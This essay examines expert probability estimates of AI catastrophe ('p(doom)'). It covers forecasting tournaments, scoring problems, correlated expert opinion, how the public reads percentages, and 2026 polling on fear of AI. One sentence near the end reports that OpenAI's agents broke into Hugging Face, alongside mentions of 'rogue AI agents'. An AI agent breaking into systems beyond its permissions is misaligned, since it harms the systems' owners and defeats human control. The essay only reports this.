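The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks. Someone choosing between estimates of 25% and 0.1% therefore can't decide by comparing the forecasters' records on the questions answered so far. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

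### Two per cent or one in thirty million

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, and at first their answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities, and asked again. Rodriguez and Harris's interview gives the median answers:

| Event by 2100 | Before seeing the examples | After seeing them | Reduction |
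|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |

A government would treat a 2% risk very differently from a one-in-30-million risk, yet the respondents had learned nothing new about AI between the two answers.

Karger's explanation is that people who name a low probability often can't tell 2% from one in 300,000. Most people think of percentages as running from 1 to 100, so someone who wants to say "very unlikely" picks a number near the bottom. But the example odds also suggested an answer to respondents. When the researchers removed the smallest odds from the list, several respondents chose the smallest that remained. They seem to have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, so one in 30 million is no better a measure of their belief than 2%.

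Asking experts for their probability of AI catastrophe may itself raise their estimates. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* notes that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero, but exaggerate them when asked to think about the event.

Hearing the known odds of another event can also raise an estimate, sometimes making it more accurate. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, who was interviewing him, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her guess to one in 70,000. The right answer is about one in 50,000. The lightning figure helped because she could reason that fatal stings are probably more common than fatal lightning strikes, but nobody has a similar comparison for AI catastrophe.

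At the time of the interview, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' mathematical training might make the effect smaller. The speaker's actions also matter. A researcher who says 30% and gives up a career to campaign for a ban is unlikely to mean one in a million. It is less clear that someone who offhandedly says 2% or 5% means it literally. An interviewer could test a 2% by pointing out that it is 6,000 times the chance of dying by lightning. If the expert then wants to lower it, they probably just meant "small".

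### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Forecasters usually grade a probability with the Brier score, which for a single event is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that one expert gives a 10% chance of human extinction by 2100 and another gives 90%.

| Forecast | Humanity survives | Humanity goes extinct |
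|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| 90% | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |

If two experts give different probabilities that AI will cause human extinction, their forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives. The score will then favour the lower forecast, even if the danger was real and humanity was lucky.

This also removes the usual reward for honesty. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that the chance of extinction is q. If somebody could score both outcomes, the forecaster's expected score would be

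q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when p = q, so the best strategy is to report what one believes. If only survival gets a score, the first term disappears. The remaining (1 − q)p² is lowest at p = 0, so even someone who is 90% sure of extinction should announce 0%. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* quotes a comment that some forecasters have joked about doing exactly this, since they won't get a score if everyone is dead. Scoring is possible for catastrophes that leave survivors, such as a permanent loss of control to AI, but the result would come too late to help anyone decide whom to believe.

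To try to get round this problem, the tournament's organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other superforecasters and experts would say about extinction, which they could check without waiting until 2100. In a separate test on short-term questions, they divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One group got no reward for accuracy, one earned more for answers close to the truth, and one earned more for answers close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The two rewarded groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first group.

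That result supports the method for questions where superforecasters are usually right. For AI catastrophe, a participant who thinks the panel is badly mistaken still earns the most by predicting the panel's mistaken estimate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments fit the subject poorly, because feedback is slow and short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

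### Experts who rely on one another

Experts who repeat a colleague's figure can look like independent sources, as can celebrities who repeat Hubinger's 10%. Karger saw this in the tournament, where one expert's only argument was to cite the risks given in Ord's book. A superforecaster replied that this was "one random philosopher's beliefs" and not evidence. Anyone who treated Ord and the expert as separate support for Ord's figure would have counted Ord's estimate twice.

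On both sides of the adversarial collaboration, one of the questions that would most change participants' minds was whether their peers changed theirs, so the sceptics' estimates may also be less independent than they look. Experts who share funders, colleagues and reading lists are likely to make the same mistakes. The project recruited its concerned experts through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded it, and from people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge.

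Hinton had a good reason to lower his figure when people he respected disagreed with him. But if they had already adjusted their own figures towards his, he was partly responding to his own earlier estimate.

Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose each expert's estimate is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average of 100 experts is typically wrong by only one point (10 ÷ √100). If instead the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average is

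10 × √(0.5 + 0.5/n),

where n is the number of experts. For 100 experts this is 7.1 points, the same as for two independent ones (10 ÷ √2 ≈ 7.1). Adding thousands more would hardly improve it. So the size of the AI Impacts survey makes it a good guide to what AI researchers think, but doesn't by itself make them right.

Pooling forecasts can still help, since the tournament's median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's. But the median couldn't correct an error that nearly everyone made, such as underestimating how fast AI would improve. Experts who state a p(doom) can help listeners by saying whose arguments or figures they relied on.

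### What the figures can and can't support

A stated probability can show that someone takes the danger seriously. Grace argues that her survey disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, whether or not the researchers were right about the risk. A low figure is weaker evidence that someone is unconcerned. Many of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought that their own estimates, around one in a thousand, were worryingly high.

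Figures can also help people find out where they disagree, as long as they answer the same question and then compare their reasons. Because the sceptics and the concerned group gave probabilities for several events and dates, they could discover that they differed mainly about timing. A single p(doom) from each group would have shown only that they disagreed.

Karger suggests using such estimates cautiously, by checking whether a decision would change between the superforecasters' 0.3% and the experts' 3%. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. It is worthwhile on either estimate, so officials don't need to know which group is right. A much more expensive measure might be worthwhile only above 1%. The experts' estimate would justify it but the superforecasters' would not, so officials should be correspondingly unsure about it. Karger also warns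 against assuming that the true probability lies between the two figures.

None of these uses treats a p(doom) as a measured rate, like the rate of fatal bee stings. Dividing the survey's 5% per century into 0.05% a year would make it look like such a rate, but no yearly count of deaths supports it. This lack of data is the strongest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against basing policy on such probabilities. It also means listeners should make little of the difference between one expert's 5% and another's 10%, since AI Impacts got both medians from the same pool of researchers by changing a few words in the question.

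## How lay listeners understand a stated probability

Valentine and Gold both think ordinary people will mistake an expert's guess about AI for a scientific finding. Psychologists can test claims like this, and have long studied how people interpret percentages. Most of their experiments concern weather, prices, unemployment or climate change. None of the experiments below asked people to interpret someone's personal probability of AI catastrophe, so they are only indirect evidence of how people understand a stated p(doom).

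### What people make of a 30% chance of rain

The chance of rain is probably the most familiar probability. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues surveyed 750 people in public places in five cities in autumn 2002. They asked what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means and offered three answers: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, which is what meteorologists mean.

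About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, between a fifth and a third did, and the most popular answer was "30% of the time". People in the European cities also rated the correct answer the least appropriate of the three. People who had heard such forecasts for a larger share of their lives were slightly more likely to answer correctly (the correlation was 0.2). Many Americans make the same mistakes, according to the psychologist Susan Joslyn in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009).

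Someone who takes "a 30% chance of rain" to mean that it will rain 30% of the time thinks it will definitely rain. A listener could similarly take "a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" to mean that a disaster will definitely happen and harm a tenth of humanity. They could hardly misread "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" this way, because "everyone" can't mean a tenth of humanity. Experts who name the specific outcome therefore avoid one of the most common misreadings of rain forecasts.

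Another misreading of the rain forecast would carry over more easily to a stated probability of AI catastrophe. Several people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that a median of 5% does not mean that "about 5% of people expect extremely bad outcomes". A listener who made this mistake about Hubinger's post would take one man's opinion for a poll in which more than a tenth of experts expected extinction.

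Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the confusion on forecasters who don't name the reference class. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. When he instead said that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, people seemed less anxious. An AI researcher has no such group to count, but can at least say the number is a personal judgement.

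Valentine contrasts p(doom) with rain forecasts, which he says come from a well-understood procedure. But Gigerenzer and colleagues quote two meteorologists at the University of Hamburg who wrote that most German rain probabilities were "only a subjective estimate of the consulting meteorologist". Germans could still sensibly use these estimates, because a forecaster who was often wrong would soon be found out. The lack of any such check on p(doom) is a better reason than its subjectivity for treating it differently from a rain forecast.

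People can also use a probability fairly well without being able to define it. Respondents to the survey said how likely rain had to be before they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. Those who understood the forecast averaged 56%, those who thought it referred to time averaged 54%, and those who thought it referred to area averaged 51%. They had presumably learned from experience what to expect on a 30% day. Nobody has that kind of experience with a 10% chance of extinction, so listeners depend more on what they think the number means.

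### Precise numbers and confident speakers

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues tested in 2014 whether precise numbers make people seem more confident. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that participants judged people who gave answers like "2,611 miles" more confident than people who gave answers like "2,600 miles". It also describes a game in which 163 people guessed the prices of items after hearing suggestions such as $60 or $63 from an audience. When the players chose audience members to advise them in later rounds, they preferred those who had been more precise. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that precision made the advisers seem more confident without making them more knowledgeable, so a charlatan could exploit it.

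This supports the complaint about spurious precision, but only for some p(doom) figures. The experiments compared precise numbers with round ones, not numbers with words. Yampolskiy's 99.99% should make him sound unusually sure, but most other figures, such as 10%, 20% and 50%, are as round as "2,600 miles". People also tend to choose round numbers when estimating. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than half of the percentages people gave in his online quiz about probability phrases were multiples of ten. Listeners who round their own estimates may recognise "10%" as a rough figure.

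Precision stops influencing listeners' judgement when they have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) explain that people rely on a precise statement because they assume the speaker is cooperative and knows enough to be precise. A person who thinks Anthropic's warnings are marketing should therefore be no more impressed by 12.4% than by 10%. A precise p(doom) is most likely to mislead people who already trust the expert.

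Research is mixed on whether precise forecasts make experts seem more credible. In a talk, Rude (2023) described some studies in which overly precise predictions may have made experts seem more credible, and others in which experts who gave ranges seemed at least as credible. Rude asked whether the difference depends on the type of uncertainty people perceive. Listeners may accept a wide range when the outcome seems to be a matter of chance, but expect a more precise answer when they think an expert ought to know. If so, the effect of stating a p(doom) would depend partly on whether listeners see AI catastrophe as a matter of chance or as an engineering question with an answer.

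### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts may leave out their doubts because they fear that people will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the number was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows their average ratings.

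| What participants read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem more uncertain without significantly reducing trust in either the number or the writers, while the sentence reduced trust in both. Pooling the first four experiments gives the same pattern. The researchers measured effects with *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and trust in the source by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Verbal statements lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21.

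The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. One group read that the rate had risen to 3.9%, another that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9%", and a third that it was an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain (*d* = 0.19), but trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much as the other readers did.

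AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concluded from this research that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That is reasonable for official statistics such as the unemployment figure, which came from a survey of the present and had a range of only about 5% either side of the estimate. A p(doom) is a personal estimate of a future risk, and its range can be much wider. If a researcher says "2% to 30%", the top of the range is fifteen times the bottom.

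Another of the experiments came closer to that, using a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, so the top was almost thirteen times the bottom. Adding this range to the estimate did not significantly reduce trust in the figure, but giving the range alone reduced it by about half a point. If people respond to AI experts in the same way, an expert would lose less trust by saying "about 10%, but it could be anywhere from 2% to 30%" than by saying "between 2% and 30%". Philosophers who think a person's credence can be a range, such as Joyce, would object that the first version contains a single figure the expert may not believe.

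In these experiments, "estimated" and "around" didn't make people see a number as more uncertain, so short hedges may go unnoticed. The second experiment, with nearly 750 people, also tested halving and doubling the range, and changing the sentence to "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. None of this significantly changed how uncertain the number seemed. People noticed that there was uncertainty, but not how much. This may be because they had nothing to compare the range with, but people who hear a p(doom) usually don't either. They might treat "2% to 30%" much as they would "9% to 11%".

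In the 11 studies reported in Gaertig and Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own prediction, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, one exception was that people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

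An AI researcher who says "I'm not sure, but maybe 10%" will probably seem less credible than one who calmly says "I'd put it at 10%", even though both have the same belief and evidence. Experts still have a reason to say "I'm not sure" if they want listeners to know how weak their evidence is.

These studies suggest that honest speakers won't lose their audience. Critics of p(doom) worry instead that audiences will believe too much, and some of the results support that worry. In all but one of the studies by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), participants were at least somewhat more likely to use an adviser's forecast instead of their own when it came with a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the right answer with a stated probability. Adding a range to a guess about AI might therefore make it more persuasive. That would be welcome if the range was well founded, but Carlsmith's and Soares's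 estimates suggest that experts can't easily tell how wide it should be.

### How people read words for probability

Experts who withhold their number can still be misunderstood, because they have to describe the danger in words instead. The best large-scale evidence on how people interpret such words comes from research on the IPCC's climate reports, which give phrases such as "likely" official numerical meanings. "Virtually certain", for example, means a probability above 99%. David Budescu and colleagues asked 10,000 people in 24 countries what these phrases meant. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% interpreted them as the IPCC intended. That share rose to 40% when the researchers included the numerical meanings alongside the phrases.

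Numbers therefore helped, but most people still didn't give the intended meaning even with it in front of them. Probability words are also hard to translate accurately. *Lost in translation?*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, found that British interpretations differed somewhat from the IPCC's definitions, while Chinese interpretations differed far more and varied more from person to person. Journalists around the world translated the September 2026 warnings, and "over 10%" is easier to translate accurately than "a serious chance".

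People in the IPCC study tended to underestimate the probabilities meant by high-probability phrases and overestimate those meant by low-probability phrases. A listener who hears that extinction is "very unlikely" might therefore imagine a larger probability than the speaker means. Kent feared the opposite, that readers would take words like "improbable" too negatively. Both can be right, because a phrase can influence people in ways other than through the number they attach to it.

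The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen has studied these other effects since the 1980s. In a lecture, Teigen (2025) described asking people about two forecasters. One says it is "possible" that the oil price will reach $20 in October, and the other says this is "not quite certain." Two-thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20 and asked which forecaster was more right. Two-thirds chose the first, even though most of the other group had thought the second gave the event a higher probability. People seem to judge a forecast partly by whether its wording draws attention to the event happening, as "possible" does, or to it not happening, as "not quite certain" does.

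This could explain how someone can take "unlikely" to mean 25% and still stop worrying. They may have the number roughly right, but the word has drawn their attention to the chance that the catastrophe won't happen. A researcher who says extinction is "possible" and one who says it is "unlikely" might both believe 10%, yet a listener would probably expect them to support different policies. This is a serious difficulty for people who want experts to use words instead of numbers, since there may be no neutral word.

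### What listeners hear in "more than 10%"

The wording around a percentage can also affect which outcome listeners focus on. Someone who believes the chance of extinction is 12% could truthfully say it is "more than 10%" or "less than 15%". In experiments on climate forecasts, Teigen and his colleagues found that such bounds direct attention in opposite ways, with "over" leading listeners to focus on the event happening. *Boundary effect*, a paper on how people judge forecasts after the event, gives the example of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean. If El Niño occurs, some listeners may think better of a forecaster who gave it "at least a 50% chance" than of one who said exactly 60%, even though 60% was closer to the outcome. "At least" implies that the forecaster expected El Niño, and may suggest that the chances were rising.

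Hubinger's ">10%" is a bound of this kind. Listeners may have inferred that he saw the risk as growing, which would be fair, since he also wrote that AI was improving itself faster than expected. They may also have inferred that his real figure was well above 10%, though it is unclear whether that would be fair. Reporters who shortened his figure to "10%" removed the basis for these inferences, so their readers may have found it less alarming.

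Teigen contrasts this research with the usual studies, which test whether listeners can work out the number a speaker had in mind. By that standard, "more than 10%" and "less than 15%" would both be accurate for someone who believes 12%. But according to the argument from candour, a speaker who can foresee that the two phrases give different impressions is responsible for choosing between them. The speaker can avoid the choice by giving both limits, as in "between 10% and 15%". If the expert doesn't have an upper limit in mind, it helps to say so.

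The direction of the wording may also affect the speaker's reputation later. If people credit a forecaster for pointing towards something that happened, they will probably blame one who pointed towards something that didn't. If there has been no catastrophe by 2036, someone who had said "less than 15%" might look wiser than Hubinger, although both statements are consistent with a belief of 12%.

### How "half of AI researchers" became a slogan

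The best-known statistic about AI and extinction comes from the answers of 162 people. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers in the summer of 2022 who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. It asked a random group of 162 for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, and 81 of the 162 gave 10% or more. A second group of 149 answered a broader question about the same outcomes resulting from any future AI advances, and their median was 5%.

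In March 2023, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) wrote in a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, that half of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had given a 10% or greater chance of extinction or similar disempowerment in a survey. Harris and Raskin repeated the claim in a talk, *The AI Dilemma*, which Harris shared as a video in April. Later that month, in the TIME article *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) extended the claim to half of all AI researchers. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers* covered the talk under a headline that left out the 10%. The table shows how the claim changed.

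| Version | Who | Probability | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question | 81 of 162 respondents | 10% or more | extinction or similar disempowerment | people unable to control AI |
| Harari and colleagues | half of "over 700" | 10% or more | extinction or similar disempowerment | future AI systems |
| Harris's talk | half of AI researchers | 10% or more | extinction | people unable to control AI |
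| Tegmark | half of AI researchers | 10% or more | extinction | AI |
| BroBible's headline | half of AI researchers | none | AI "could" cause extinction | AI |

The New York Times essay reported the outcome correctly but attached the 10% to the wrong cause, since the median for "future AI advances" in general was 5%. Harris's talk gave the right cause but left out disempowerment. Tegmark's article left it out too, so both described respondents who feared that people would survive without any control over their future as people who expected that everyone might die.

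The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the claim false in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* and asked the New York Times and TIME to publish corrections. She credited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell with pointing out that only 81 respondents had given a probability of 10% or more. She also objected that some respondents were students and that AI Impacts got much of its funding from organisations worried about AI risk. Sundin calculated in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that 4% of the people contacted (162 of 4,271) had answered the question.

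That 4% is misleading too. The organisers never showed the question to most of the people who took the survey. Grace explains in AI Impacts' FAQ that questions were assigned at random so that the survey could cover more of them, which makes each smaller group an unbiased sample of everyone who took part. A result of 81 out of 162 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the share among all 738 respondents was probably between 42% and 58%. The median was the same in the larger 2023 survey.

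The 83% who never replied are a bigger problem than the small group. The share of all those contacted who would give at least 10% could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the non-respondents would, to 91%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is at all likely, and Grace has evidence that worried researchers didn't distort the result much. But some sceptics do stay away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the 2023 questions and declined because many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

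The claim about "half" therefore holds up better than the critics suggested, if it refers to people who answered the survey. The claim about "extinction" is weaker. Grace accepts that reducing the result to a risk of extinction can mislead, and says there is some evidence that respondents put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction. Some mentioned other outcomes in their written comments.

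Another question in the 2022 survey would have supported a more careful statement. It asked people to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. Sundin counts 559 answers, and AI Impacts reports that 48% of respondents gave at least 10% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A quarter gave it 0%. Sundin notes that 20% of respondents gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while 9% gave an extremely bad one at least that chance. He suggests that a writer could use the same data to produce the headline "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!"

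The New York Times essay and Tegmark's article also made the figure seem more authoritative than a bare percentage would. Harari and his co-authors asked readers to imagine that half the engineers who built an aircraft gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Tegmark imagined half of all astronomers giving an asteroid a 10% chance of causing extinction. Like the Boeing comparison, these examples encourage readers to treat the estimates as findings. Sundin replied that there is no aircraft yet, or even a blueprint. He compared asking AI researchers about the risk to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. People who saw these comparisons may well have mistaken guesses for measurements, but the comparisons would be at least as much to blame as the number.

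### What a test of AI statements would have to find

To prove that stating a p(doom) misleads the public, an experimenter could show people a real statement, such as Hubinger's, in several versions. The charge would need four findings:

1. Most listeners think the number comes from measurements, a model or a method that experts agree on.
2. Fewer of them think this when the same speaker, with the same job, says "a serious chance" instead.
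3. Listeners who learn that the number is a personal judgement change their own estimate, or their opinion about what to do.
4. A sentence of explanation next to the number does not prevent the mistake.

The second finding is necessary because people might defer to Anthropic's head of alignment science whatever he said. If they did, his job title would be causing the deference, and removing the percentage wouldn't help. The third matters because a misunderstanding can be harmless, as it nearly was for the people deciding whether to take an umbrella. Without the fourth, the experiment would support explaining the number rather than withholding it. Axios has already published a suitable explanation. In September 2026 it told readers that there is "no scientific way to determine the odds" and that p(doom) is shorthand for a best guess.

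The experimenter should also ask listeners what probability they think the speaker has in mind. Suppose nearly everyone who hears "10%" correctly identifies the speaker's probability, but 60% take the number for a scientific finding. Suppose also that only 30% of those who hear "a serious chance" take it for a finding, but the group's guesses at the speaker's probability range from 5% to 70%. Stating the number would then mislead more listeners about the evidence but fewer about the speaker's opinion. Critics and defenders of p(doom) would still have to decide which mistake is worse.

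## Effects on fear, young people and political action

Whether people understand a stated probability is a separate question from whether it distresses them or changes what they do. Forlini expected the warnings of September 2026 to produce anxiety instead of change, while Lorenz expected "terrible policy". Polls, therapists' reports and the political record give some evidence about both predictions, but most of it concerns warnings about AI in general, and very little isolates the effect of stating a percentage.

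### Polls before the September posts

Well before Hubinger gave his figure, many Americans told pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said this was somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). But in a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, only 27% thought AI was likely to make humans extinct, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The lower figure probably doesn't mean that fear halved in eight months. The first poll covered all adults and the second registered voters, and people may find it easier to agree that AI could "destroy humanity" than that it will make humans extinct.

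Following one question over time is a better way to look for change. Since April 2023, the polling company YouGov (2023) has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned. The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing website that reported YouGov's results.

| Interviews | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned | Reported by |
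|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | YouGov |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% | YouGov |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | YouGov |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% | YouGov |

An earlier poll by YouGov (2024) put the share at 39%, and YouGov (2025) reported that concern had begun to rise again after March 2025. So concern fell by about ten points and then recovered, all before the September posts. It fell while Hinton, Bengio and Christiano were giving their probabilities to journalists. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each new p(doom) makes the public more afraid, though it doesn't show that the figures reassured anyone.

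"Concerned" is also a mild word. In the second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. In spring 2026, 18% of respondents were very concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 63% for misleading deepfakes and 45% for AI replacing human jobs.

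Naming a cause also seems to raise the answers. In April 2023, 43% of respondents were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, fewer than the 46% who were concerned about AI ending it. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned, slightly fewer than for AI a month later. AI researchers were inconsistent in the same way when AI Impacts named a specific cause of catastrophe.

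### Polls after the posts

Politico's pollster, Public First, interviewed 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September 2026, within a week of Hubinger's post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which adds up to 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Landymore's headline exaggerates, because the poll asked how large the risk was, and someone can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

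The Yahoo and Politico pollsters asked different questions, so their results don't show that "the belief rose on cue", as SmarterArticles concluded after earlier citing Yahoo's 53%. Someone who agrees with Hubinger that the chance of extinction is a little over 10% could reasonably call the risk moderate but not call extinction likely. That person would count towards Politico's 63% but not Yahoo's 53%, without having changed their mind.

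On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. YouGov's figure from the spring was much lower, at 45%, but the questions again differ. YouGov asked about AI actually ending the human race, while Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" covers a much wider range of possibilities. In addition, 18% of YouGov's respondents weren't sure, compared with almost none of Quinnipiac's. Without the undecided, the figures are 54% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac. The remaining 20-point gap could come from the wording, the polling methods, the events of September or some mixture of these.

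Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% of Americans thought it would, which Quinnipiac called little changed. The comparison covers the whole episode, but people could easily become more worried about extinction without expecting more harm from AI in daily life.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which is also a broader fear than extinction. In October, *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reported a survey in which fear of AI outranked fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill. The ranking doesn't show how often either fear troubles people, or whether those who fear AI are thinking of extinction.

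YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. YouGov seems to have published this between its reports on polls from late August and from 18–21 September, so the interviews may have taken place just before or just after Hubinger's post. In either case, a comparison with 2023 can't separate the effect of one week's news from that of the previous three years. If the interviews did come afterwards, conservatives were about as concerned after the posts as they had been three years earlier.

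### Whether the percentage moved anyone

Even a clear rise in September would be hard to attribute to the 10% estimate, because other events could also have caused it. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Coxon's post, which gave no probability, reached far more people than Hubinger's. On 12 September, the day before Politico's interviews began, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the growth of their systems' capabilities. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. Quinnipiac introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" and didn't mention anyone's probability of extinction.

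Two YouGov polls from April 2023 provide a small test of how a warning affects concern about extinction, though the warning didn't include a percentage. In the first, on 3 April, YouGov asked about a proposed pause in AI development, quoting technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", before it asked about extinction. In the second, it asked about extinction first. Concern was 46% both times, so the warning made no visible difference. However, YouGov also changed several other things between the polls, which might have hidden an effect.

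The second test was a proper experiment. YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three questions about a six-month pause:

| Version of the question | Support a pause | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Technology leaders' fears | 61% | 19% |
| Leaders' fears and critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

With about 330 people answering each version, chance alone could easily produce a four-point difference. An experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were much larger, but they didn't test the effect of a percentage either. The polls support the claim that Americans are worried about AI and extinction, but without such a test they can't show that stated probabilities caused the worry.

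### What therapists report

*AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) collects accounts from therapists who say that more clients are bringing up AI. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, told the *New York Times* that she regularly hears fears about AI, even from clients outside the technology industry, and that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, wrote of "techistential dread", his term for the dizzying uncertainty about whether a new technology will help or hurt people.

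These accounts suggest that some people are suffering, but they are weak evidence of how many or why. People who see a therapist are more likely than others to be anxious already, and Silicon Valley has unusually many people whose jobs depend on AI. The term "AI anxiety" would cover both clients who fear losing a job and clients who fear extinction. Neither therapist gave a count, and without one nobody can check Coleman's prediction that the number of such clients will probably "rise exponentially".

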